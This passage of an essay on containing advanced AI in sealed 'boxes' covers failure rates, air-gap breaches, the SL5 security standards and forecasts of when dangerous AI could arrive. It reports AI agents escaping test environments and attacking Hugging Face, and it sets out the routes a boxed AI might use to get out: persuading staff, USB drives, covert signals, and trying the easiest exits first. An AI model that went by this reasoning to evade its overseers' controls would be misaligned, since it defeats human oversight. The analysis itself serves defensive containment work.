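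A one-time pad protects a secret from an AI that is already at large, while a box has to keep the AI from getting out. The box's owners could use a pad to encrypt a stored backup of the AI's weights and keep the key in a different building. But the key would have to be as large as the weights, and the owners would have to decrypt the weights before running the system normally. Encrypting the backup also wouldn't limit what the AI could say through an approved channel.

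Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider people a weak point too. They argue that persuasion may fail and that an AI that tries it risks detection. They propose requiring several people to approve an action, or dividing a secret among several people so that no single person can reveal it. Each layer is meant to make the attacker use more time, computing power or energy and to give the defenders another chance to notice. The delay helps only if someone acts on the warning, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

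One critic of the RAND report objected that human attackers have already defeated many of these safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, crossed an air gap, and attackers can trick people into defeating metal shielding or encryption. Limiting bandwidth may not help if the attacker needs only a few bits. The critic also doubted that defenders would have time for the repeated evaluations RAND recommends, since these could take years and an AI might improve much faster. But the critic welcomed the idea of making an attacker persuade several people in a row, and did not think the whole approach could be dismissed.

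These are good criticisms of how people use safeguards, but they aren't evidence of new physics. Stuxnet reached its target through ordinary means, most likely a USB drive, and the other examples also depend on someone's mistake. The critic's remaining point does concern new science. If a superintelligence turned an unknown effect into a weapon, as physicists did with nuclear fission, or steered a large object from space towards the Earth, encryption would protect no one. But an AI would need factories, laboratories or spacecraft to do either, and a sealed box can deny it all of these as long as the people outside don't build them for it.

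## Keeping a box sealed for twenty years

Even if no unknown physics can defeat a box, its owners still have to keep it shut. Over twenty years, seals wear, chips fail, employees leave and managers change their priorities. Engineers who study equipment that has to last this long start from its hazard rate, which here is the chance that a box intact at the start of a year fails during that year.

### The survival calculation

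If the hazard rate is p every year, the chance that a box holds for n years is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A box with a 1% chance of failing each year has an 82% chance of lasting twenty years, and one with a 10% chance of failing each year has only a 12% chance. For a 99% chance of lasting twenty years, the annual chance of failure would have to be about 0.05%, or one failure in every 2,000 years of operation. A laboratory that needed the box for only one year could reach 99% with a 1% chance of failure, which is about twenty times higher.

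The more boxes there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold. If ten laboratories each had a box with a 99% chance of lasting twenty years, and the boxes failed independently, the chance that all ten held would be about 90%.

| Yearly hazard | One box lasts ten years | One box lasts twenty years | Ten boxes all last twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 13% |
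| 10% | 35% | 12% | Almost zero |
| 0.1%, doubling every four years | 98% | 85% | 19% |
| 0.1%, doubling every two years | 93% | 3% | Almost zero |

A box whose hazard began at 0.1% and doubled every two years would probably stay sealed for the first decade, then almost certainly fail in the second. A good early record is therefore weak evidence that a box will stay sealed in later years.

Nobody could confirm an annual hazard as low as 0.05% by watching boxes. To be 95% confident that the hazard was that low, observers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a failure, such as 300 identical boxes running for twenty years each. The owners would instead have to estimate the hazard from tests of the parts and the records of other sealed places.

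### Why the hazard would change

The formula assumes that year nineteen is no more dangerous than year one. Some equipment is most likely to fail in its first years, before people have found and repaired the faults it came with. Such repairs would make a box safer too, but its risk of failure could later rise for several reasons.

The system inside may become more capable. In 2026, models completed AISI's hardest test network only eight months after the first model completed its small, weakly defended one, so defenses that stay the same can quickly become less effective.

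Outsiders also discover more flaws in the containment system over time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a median of five years between an attacker's discovery of an unknown software flaw and its discovery by anyone else. Each update to a sealed machine has to cross the air gap, which gives someone a chance to tamper with it, but a machine that never receives updates keeps every flaw that people have found since its owners sealed it.

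The staff will change over twenty years. If a team of 20 replaces two people a year, about 60 people will have had access by the end, and most of them will have joined when the box already had a long record of success. People can also get used to warnings. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while before the attack on Hugging Face.

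Few computers run for twenty years, so the owners would probably replace most of the hardware at least once. Each replacement means opening the box and trusting a supplier again.

Several layers of protection help only if somebody maintains them. For example, a box might have eight independent layers, each with a 10% chance of failing in any year, and stay sealed as long as one of them works. If the owners inspect every layer each year and repair the broken ones, the chance that all eight fail in the same year at some point in twenty years is about one in five million. If nobody inspects them, broken layers stay broken, and the chance that all eight have failed after twenty years is about 35%.

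Real layers aren't fully independent. Two locks from one manufacturer may share a defect, and a corrupt manager may be able to switch off several protections. If a common cause had a 0.5% chance each year of defeating all eight layers, the box would have only about a 90% chance of lasting twenty years, however well the staff maintained it.

Separate boxes can share a flaw. If ten boxes used the same chip and its flaws were the only danger, they would tend to hold or fail together. If each had a 99% chance of lasting, the chance that all ten lasted would be closer to 99% than to the roughly 90% expected if they failed independently, but discovering a single flaw could open all of them.

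### Breaches of air-gapped networks

Governments and companies have used air-gapped networks for decades, and attacks on these networks are the closest record of how sealing fails. The security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known sets of malicious tools built for such attacks. It found 17 from a fifteen-year period, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 performed some form of espionage and used USB drives to carry data across the gap.

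According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, a group called GoldenJackal also used USB drives to steal information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times. RAND describes a 2008 infection of the US Department of Defense that began with a USB device someone had found in a car park at a base in the Middle East. The infection led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

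Attackers can use security products to get into an isolated system. Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* describes an espionage group, active mainly against Japan and South Korea, that targeted one type of secure USB drive. A South Korean defence company made the drive with features meant to satisfy the country's security guidelines. An organisation that followed the rules and bought the approved drive could therefore have been more exposed than one that used no drives.

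Some of these tools went unnoticed for years. SecurityWeek reports that one dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. With a similar nine-year delay, a box that seemed intact after twenty years would give us good evidence only that it had stayed sealed for the first eleven.

Accidental connections are common as well. Many classified networks automatically test whether they can communicate with the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. RAND doesn't give the number of networks, so the rate per network is unknown, and a brief connection is much less serious than a theft. But these events happened even though the operators were trying hard to keep the networks isolated.

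The record of known breaches of air-gapped networks isn't enough to estimate a hazard rate for a box, because nobody has published how many such networks exist or how many breaches remain secret. The record also understates the threat from a boxed AI, which starts inside and doesn't have to break in first.

In another respect the comparison is too pessimistic, because people carry files in and out of an ordinary air-gapped office all the time, and a box could have much stricter rules. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning every drive before use, and regularly examining the isolated machines. A box with no removable media would have closed the route that all 17 sets of tools used. Its owners could send questions in through hardware that passes data in only one direction, and get answers back through a separate, very narrow path.

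### Biological laboratories

High-security biological laboratories must also keep something dangerous inside while people work with it. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that counted 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021. Staff mistakes in carrying out procedures accounted for 69.3% of them.

People make mistakes even in simple tasks. In experiments with fluorescent tracers, they made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 uses of a pipette, depending partly on their experience. If staff carried one item into or out of the box every working day, they would make about 5,000 crossings in twenty years and, at the laboratory rates, mishandle between 5 and 130 of them. Most of these mistakes would do no harm, but several could give the system an opportunity to escape.

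Other failures came from neglected equipment. Garbuglia and colleagues link a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain to a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site. In 2019 a Chinese institute used expired disinfectant, and bacteria spread through the air to its staff and the surrounding community. By the end of November 2020, the local health authority had reported 10,528 cases. A box also has parts that nobody checks while they seem to work, such as door seals, power filters and alarm sensors.

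Organisations also forget what they own. In 2014, vials dated from 1946 to 1964, some containing the smallpox virus, turned up in unsecured storage on a US government research campus. The equivalent for a box would be an unrecorded backup of the weights left in a cupboard, outside the walls that protect the main machine.

More encouragingly, fewer than 2% of the releases that American laboratories reported between 2004 and 2010 infected anyone. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 639 reports of releases of dangerous agents and toxins in that period, eleven of which involved infections. None of the infected people died or passed the disease to anyone else. This suggests that when one barrier fails, the next usually holds.

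These figures don't give a hazard rate either. Garbuglia and colleagues believe the true number of incidents is higher, because laboratories often have no duty to report them. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, earlier lists of such events are all incomplete, partly because they rely on case studies that depend on people reporting their own accidents. Estimates of how many laboratories work at the highest safety level range from 43 to 110.

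The comparison with virus labs holds well for tired staff, old pipes and lost samples, but not for deliberate attack, because a virus can't study its guards or wait for a careless one. A virus can also multiply from a tiny escaped sample, whereas an AI needs most of its weights file and a powerful computer to run. An accidental leak is therefore much less likely to release a working copy of an AI.

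### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants show that an industry can routinely keep critical computers off the internet. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems like those in nuclear plants, which are often air-gapped. She told Booth that the nuclear industry and large technology companies have very different ideas of what is safe. Even so, RAND notes several cases in which USB sticks or similar devices infected American nuclear plants.

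Like a reactor, a box needs layers of protection, constant maintenance and staff who follow procedures even when nothing seems wrong. A reactor is easier to contain because engineers can calculate how it will behave, and it won't change its behaviour to defeat their calculations. Customers can also use its electricity without endangering containment. A box produces information, which could persuade the people who receive it to open the box, so the owners can't separate the useful output from the danger as easily.

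### Security Level 5

The strictest published targets for guarding AI systems come from computer security. RAND defined five security levels, each meant to resist a more capable attacker. A system at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Its weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers, and an attacker has to get through eight independent layers of security. Everyone who enters is supervised, and staff may not connect an outside device even to repair an urgent fault.

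In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed plan, the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that works with security engineers from leading AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

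The design puts an air gap around a network that may cover several sites, joined by encrypted links. The weights stay inside "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and approved programs can run. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. This limit works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

The draft is mainly about foreign states, but it also treats an AI with harmful aims as a kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against foreign states and against such an AI overlap substantially, and they leave AI-specific measures for later versions. Several of their controls, and one of RAND's, would help contain an AI.

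| Control | Against a thief | Against the AI inside |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Blocks remote break-ins | Removes every live route to the internet |
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes copying the weights too slow | Does the same, but lets short messages through |
| Shielded racks | Stop eavesdropping | Weaken any signals the AI sends on purpose |
| Only approved programs near the weights | Keeps out an intruder's software | Restricts what the AI can run there |
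| Two authorised people always present | One bribed employee is not enough | One persuaded employee is not enough |
| Screening of incoming data | Catches some poisoned files | May catch instructions from an accomplice |
| Answers that always take the same time (RAND) | Hides clues about the weights | Removes timing as a way to send a message |
| Guards, locks and background checks | Central | Little direct effect |

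Some parts of the design protect against thieves better than they contain a superintelligence. Thiergart and colleagues expect AIs to write and run their own research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. This protects the weights but gives the AI's programs access to more machines. Large data transfers between enclaves would require carrying encrypted storage devices from one to another. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge in their draft that no available method of screening incoming data is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

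To reduce the danger of common flaws, the draft requires each link between sites to have at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a fault in one doesn't expose the traffic. Using different manufacturers is harder for AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that only a few companies sell the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand changes. Boxes in different countries might well contain the same chips.

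That analysis compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train AI, and concluded that none was designed for this purpose. Traffic between the chips is so heavy that ordinary monitoring may be infeasible, and there are no points at which to inspect it. A break-in can spread across a whole cluster through the small controllers that manage the machines. Long training runs also save regular checkpoints, each a portable copy of the model. The Foundation was concerned with theft and sabotage, but an AI that took over the controllers from inside would gain the same reach as an intruder.

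American officials have begun to fill these gaps. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a draft analysis from NIST, and NIST (2026) put the SL5 draft on a workshop agenda alongside a RAND standard for level three. Much other work on sealed AI has a different purpose. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), for example, argues for air-gapped systems to protect users' data from cloud companies, not to protect anyone from the AI.

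### What sealing costs

MIRI estimated that shielding a group of racks would cost no more than 0.5% of the price of the hardware. But Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. Nevo adds that no existing facility can both make full use of the leading AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The paper proposes starting with small government pilots that run finished models but don't train them from scratch.

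Work at a sealed site would also be slower. Companies now spread large training runs across distant buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues think their limit on outgoing data may make this infeasible. Researchers could not write and test code interactively where the weights are kept. A company would earn nothing from customers on a model that never leaves the enclave, so the arrangement makes most sense for a company that values its AI mainly for research.

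Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't accept these costs unprompted. If someone stole or sabotaged a company's system, the company would bear only a fraction of the total harm. A company that accepts the costs alone also falls behind its competitors, as Babcock and colleagues had warned.

The escapes of 2026 nevertheless made laboratories more willing to give up internet access. Anthropic stopped using the live web in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline environments for training and testing the company's most advanced models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the decision to the series of incidents. Going offline is weaker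 than an air gap if only software separates the machines from the internet, but even this would have seemed a large sacrifice a year earlier.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most of its work only after strengthening its security and reconsidering how it designs tests.

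Security specialists disagree about how strictly to isolate AI models during testing. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some experts thought the most capable models might need fully separate test sites. But a month later, the Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported an argument by Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, possibly including the internet, because a test has to resemble the threat it measures.

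Lahav has a point that a model may behave differently if it recognises a simulated internet, which may lead a laboratory to underestimate the model and build too weak a box. This supports connecting a model for a particular test, with monitoring and a plan for stopping it, but not keeping it connected during the rest of its training. The argument also becomes less persuasive as models improve, because the test then exposes outsiders to a more capable attacker.

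### Rules, and other people's systems

In July 2026 Booth reported that no laws governed the security of AI systems that companies use internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, said that under such a high bar "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

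High reporting thresholds also leave owners without the evidence they need to estimate a hazard rate. Warning signs such as a broken sensor, an unexplained signal or a skipped check would normally appear before a box failed. If each company keeps these signs private, the others can't learn that they have the same fault. Biological laboratories still have this problem after more than a century of recorded accidents.

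A box also protects people only from the system inside it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can use and modify openly available models with little oversight. Suppose nine developers each had a box with a 99% chance of lasting twenty years, and a tenth had one with a 10% chance of failing each year. The chance that all ten would last twenty years is about 11%, so most of the money spent on the nine good boxes would have bought very little safety.

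An AI that escaped from one laboratory could also weaken containment at the others. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Such an AI could give a newly boxed AI the outside help it would otherwise lack, or steal what the other laboratories were guarding. The ten hazards would then no longer be independent, because one failure would raise the risk of the others.

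One response is to have fewer boxes. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined how the US government could run a single national project, with fixed thresholds for pausing and a board that could block the training of a new model. By the simple calculation, replacing ten independent boxes with one of the same quality raises the chance of twenty years without a failure from 90% to 99%. Using one box would also make everything depend on one design and one chain of command. An American project could not control what other countries built, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that it also develop ways to verify international limits on AI.

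## Why some argue the threat is far off

A box that lasts twenty years is worth its cost only if something dangerous is likely to be inside it during that time. People who doubt this usually rely on one or more of these claims:

- A superintelligence is still decades away.
- Intelligence by itself gives a machine much less power than pessimists fear.
- An escape through exotic physics is remote, even if escapes through software or people are close.

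Any of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, a superintelligence could arrive in 2028 and still be unable to escape a well-sealed computing environment, so evidence that AI is improving quickly doesn't refute all three.

### Dates, and the condition attached to them

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked them when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. A box sealed in December 2026 would complete its twenty years in December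 2046, shortly before both dates.

Panelists named a year on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. If the chance rises evenly from 25% in 2039 to 50% in 2050, it reaches about 41% in 2046. Multiplying by 80% gives about 33%. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but a one-in-three chance within the box's lifetime is a poor reason not to build one.

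The institute's definition is also poorly suited to questions about containment. An AI that met it would still fall short of superintelligence, which suggests that the threat is further off. However, the definition covers only commercially available systems, so it excludes any system kept sealed. It also requires skill in every occupation, but a system might escape containment without being able to audit a company's accounts.

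*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In it, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will take decades because developers first have to turn new methods into products, and people then have to reorganise their work around those products. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

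In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) conceded that AI's capabilities would probably keep improving quickly, but thought that slow-moving people and organisations would delay the effects. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) distinguished four milestones: AI that builds its own successor, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Narayanan argued that none of these implies any of the others, so a company might build an AI that builds its own successor in the next year and still be far from the other three.

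Most of this argument concerns when AI will change society, and a box may be necessary long before then. A single laboratory could build a dangerous system that no hospital or law firm had ever used. The claim that AI remains weak at open-ended work does bear on when such a system could arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan's group had AI agents carry out research and write papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Narayanan thinks AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that creative research is not one of them. If so, AI will take longer to invent its own successors. But success at escaping a sandbox is easy to verify, since each attempt either works or fails, so this weakness would do little to prevent an escape.

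Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, doubts the current technology. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs. These models are meant to help AI better understand its surroundings and what will happen next. In October, LeCun told journalists in Seoul that AI develops gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*.

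The exception for software and mathematics is a very large one for containment, because sandboxes are software and the encryption that might protect them is mathematics. A system that understands the physical world poorly could still be excellent at attacking both. Gradual progress can also be fast, as when the UK's test networks went from first defeat to complete defeat in eight months.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

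In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

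| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
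| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters | None by now | None so far |

Todd gave two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. While scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a tiny score can quickly become a large one.

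The errors were greatest in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The same panel later gave the 2050 date. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that by the end of November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. This early success suggests that the panel expected a much longer wait, though it doesn't show that the 60% forecast was wrong.

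AI progress also came close to the panel's year-end forecasts before its 2026 survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answers were between three and four hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about twice the figure when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2030, although reaching eight hours from METR's result would take less than one and a half more doublings.

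This record weakens the claim that superintelligence is decades away, but it doesn't establish a better date. Forecasters made their worst errors about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, whereas the 2050 forecast covers every kind of non-physical work. They were right that the economy would change little by now. In the summer of 2025, the panel's superforecasters most often expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often chose a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

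Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February 2026, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it further, not counting any help from AI in doing the research.

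The same forecasters have changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that they moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines. In *AI #195* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not. A sealed environment takes years to design and build, so owners who waited for the forecasters to agree would probably start too late.

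Broader measurements also show rapid progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. Nobody knows what score would correspond to superintelligence, so the index can show whether progress is slowing or accelerating but not when superintelligence will arrive.

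METR found a sharper acceleration in November, using OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text after only their initial training. The prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, whereas the usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This makes it harder to argue that current methods are reaching their limits. It doesn't answer LeCun's objection that predicting text is the wrong skill for understanding the world. The text in the test was also OpenAI's own code, and LeCun already grants that AI is good at coding.

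Anthropic's survey, published in October, found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff know the technology well and may have seen models that the public hasn't, but their careers depend on its success and they often have money invested in it. By Todd's scoring, people in their position have recently been a better guide to AI's abilities than outsiders. The survey provides little evidence of how much power such an AI would have, because a system capable of a great discovery might still need a laboratory to make it.

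### What intelligence can't speed up

Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change the world around it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as expecting control to remain mainly with people and organisations. On this view, a laboratory could make an AI far more capable without making it much more powerful.

Narayanan's main example is medicine. Even if an AI designed a perfect drug today, clinical trials would often still need thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years. Other tasks have limits that no amount of thought can remove. Nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere now grow into very different weather later. Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting and that people already perform close to the limit in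 them.

History provides some support for the view that the threat is far off. People had brains much like ours for many thousands of years before anyone smelted metal or built an engine. Narayanan points out that we would look superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past because we have inherited more knowledge and better tools, not because our biology is better. A boxed AI trained on the internet would inherit most of that knowledge too, so in this comparison its owners would have an advantage only in tools. They can keep the AI away from workshops and laboratories, but it will always have at least one tool, the computer it runs on.

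*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. A containment box is one such limit, so the argument supports building good boxes, or at least gives no reason to object to them. But the original essay describes people keeping control of advanced AI, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that this account does not extend to superintelligence. The essay therefore can't settle whether a box would hold a superintelligence.

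Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed similar limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, although he expected very powerful AI soon. The table applies each limit to a sealed machine.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Effect on an escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world has its own speed | Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter | Strong if the system needs something built; weak against software, which responds at once |
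| Data may be missing | Particle physicists can't choose between theories without new measurements | Strong against new physics; weaker against software whose code is public |
| Some things are chaotic | The motion of three bodies attracting one another | Makes long plans that depend on events outside unreliable |
| People impose constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials | None on a system that ignores rules; the walls have to replace them |
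| Physical laws are absolute | Nothing travels faster than light | Caps how fast any channel can carry information |

Amodei expected these limits to slow AI heavily at first, but thought intelligence would later find ways around many of them. He predicted that AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Kapoor and colleagues consider such predictions mistaken because the predictions ignore regulation and the slowness of organisations. Both sides accept that the limits exist, but they disagree about how quickly a very capable mind can get around them, which nobody has been able to measure.

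The limits in the table are less reassuring about an escape, because they are strongest where the system would need new data or physical equipment and weakest for tasks that only involve software. An AI might get out of a badly built sandbox in an afternoon even if it could make no progress on cancer for ten years.

Poor reliability also limits AI agents, but it does more to keep businesses from using them than to keep them contained. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A bank can't use an agent that fails unpredictably, but an agent trying to escape needs to succeed only once. If it failed 70% of the time, it would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Unreliability helps containment only if a failed attempt raises an alarm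 and somebody responds.

### A ceiling set by physics

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts looks for an absolute limit on machine intelligence. He starts from the fact that AI runs on physical chips, which cost money and take up space. When he wrote it, a computer able to train a leading model cost about $100 million. If each generation costs ten times as much as the last, companies could afford two or three more, and the entire world economy about five.

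Chips and data centres have technical limits too. Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink by only another factor of four before heat starts to cause errors. Chips in a larger data centre are also further apart, and signals between them can't travel faster than light, so a very large machine spends more of its time waiting for signals to arrive.

If money and engineering were no obstacle, gravity would eventually be one. When someone piles up N identical servers, the mass M of the pile grows in proportion to N, but its radius R grows only as the cube root of N. The ratio between them therefore keeps falling:

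R/M ∝ N^(−2/3)

Matter collapses into a black hole once the ratio of its radius to its mass falls below a fixed value, so a large enough pile of servers must collapse. Roberts puts the limit at about 10³⁷ graphics processors. That many would weigh about as much as 80 million suns, based on the weight of the servers used in the calculation.

Roberts's essay concludes that physical limits matter to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to those who regard it as a very powerful technology. Roberts also notes that people do science without any graphics processors, so a limit on the number of processors may not limit what AI can discover. No laboratory will ever need to contain an infinitely powerful machine, and Roberts doesn't suggest otherwise, but a system far below all these limits could still be much more intelligent than its gatekeepers.

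Sequoia Capital, which published the essay, is a venture capital firm that invests in AI and benefits if readers see AI as a promising technology rather than a threat. The physics is standard regardless of who published it. The economic estimate deserves more caution because it dates from the time of GPT-4 and mostly leaves out better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Roberts thought private money might last until GPT-6 or GPT-7. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and benchmark scores show no sign of levelling off.

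The owners of a box can impose a much lower limit than Roberts's because they choose how many chips the system has and how much electricity it receives. They can measure both of these, but not the system's intentions.

### Obstacles in a story and in practice

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and argued that intelligence is not the same as power. The book describes Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories and eventually takes over the world. Kraus observed that each step meets an obstacle that people could strengthen. If AI companies guarded their weights better, Sable might not get a copy out. If biological laboratories improved their security, it might not be able to start a pandemic. Cheap AI monitors could also read everything it wrote, and other capable AIs might oppose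 it.

Kraus accepted that a superintelligence could greatly speed up research, but thought inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might remain hard, especially for a system only moderately better than people. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which every plan the system makes succeeds. It also strengthens the case for containment, since most of the obstacles Kraus lists are parts of a good box or of the security around it.

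Events since then have tested some of Kraus's other criticisms. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training, and within a year of the review a real system, Claude, had helped to prove it. No takeover followed, which supports Kraus's distinction, though Claude was working on a proof and had no plan to seize anything. Kraus also thought it unrealistic that intelligence agencies would always blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, or that its developers would do no real safety testing. In the July break-in, Hugging Face didn't know at first that AI agents were responsible, and OpenAI, which did test its models, had let the agents continue after an alarm. Real institutions were more careful than those in the story, but not by as much as Kraus had expected.

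### Why a system would try the easy exits first

The claim about exotic physics depends less on dates or on the power of intelligence than on an attacker's choices. Burglars don't tunnel through a wall when a window is open. The same reasoning applies to a boxed AI:

1. A box may have several exits, including software flaws, careless procedures, persuadable people, known physical signals and perhaps unknown physics.
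2. Trying any of them costs the system time, computing power and a risk of discovery.
3. Unknown physics costs the most, because the system would first have to find a usable effect, probably without experiments, and then control it with ordinary hardware.
4. A capable system would therefore turn to unknown physics only after the owners had closed the cheaper exits.

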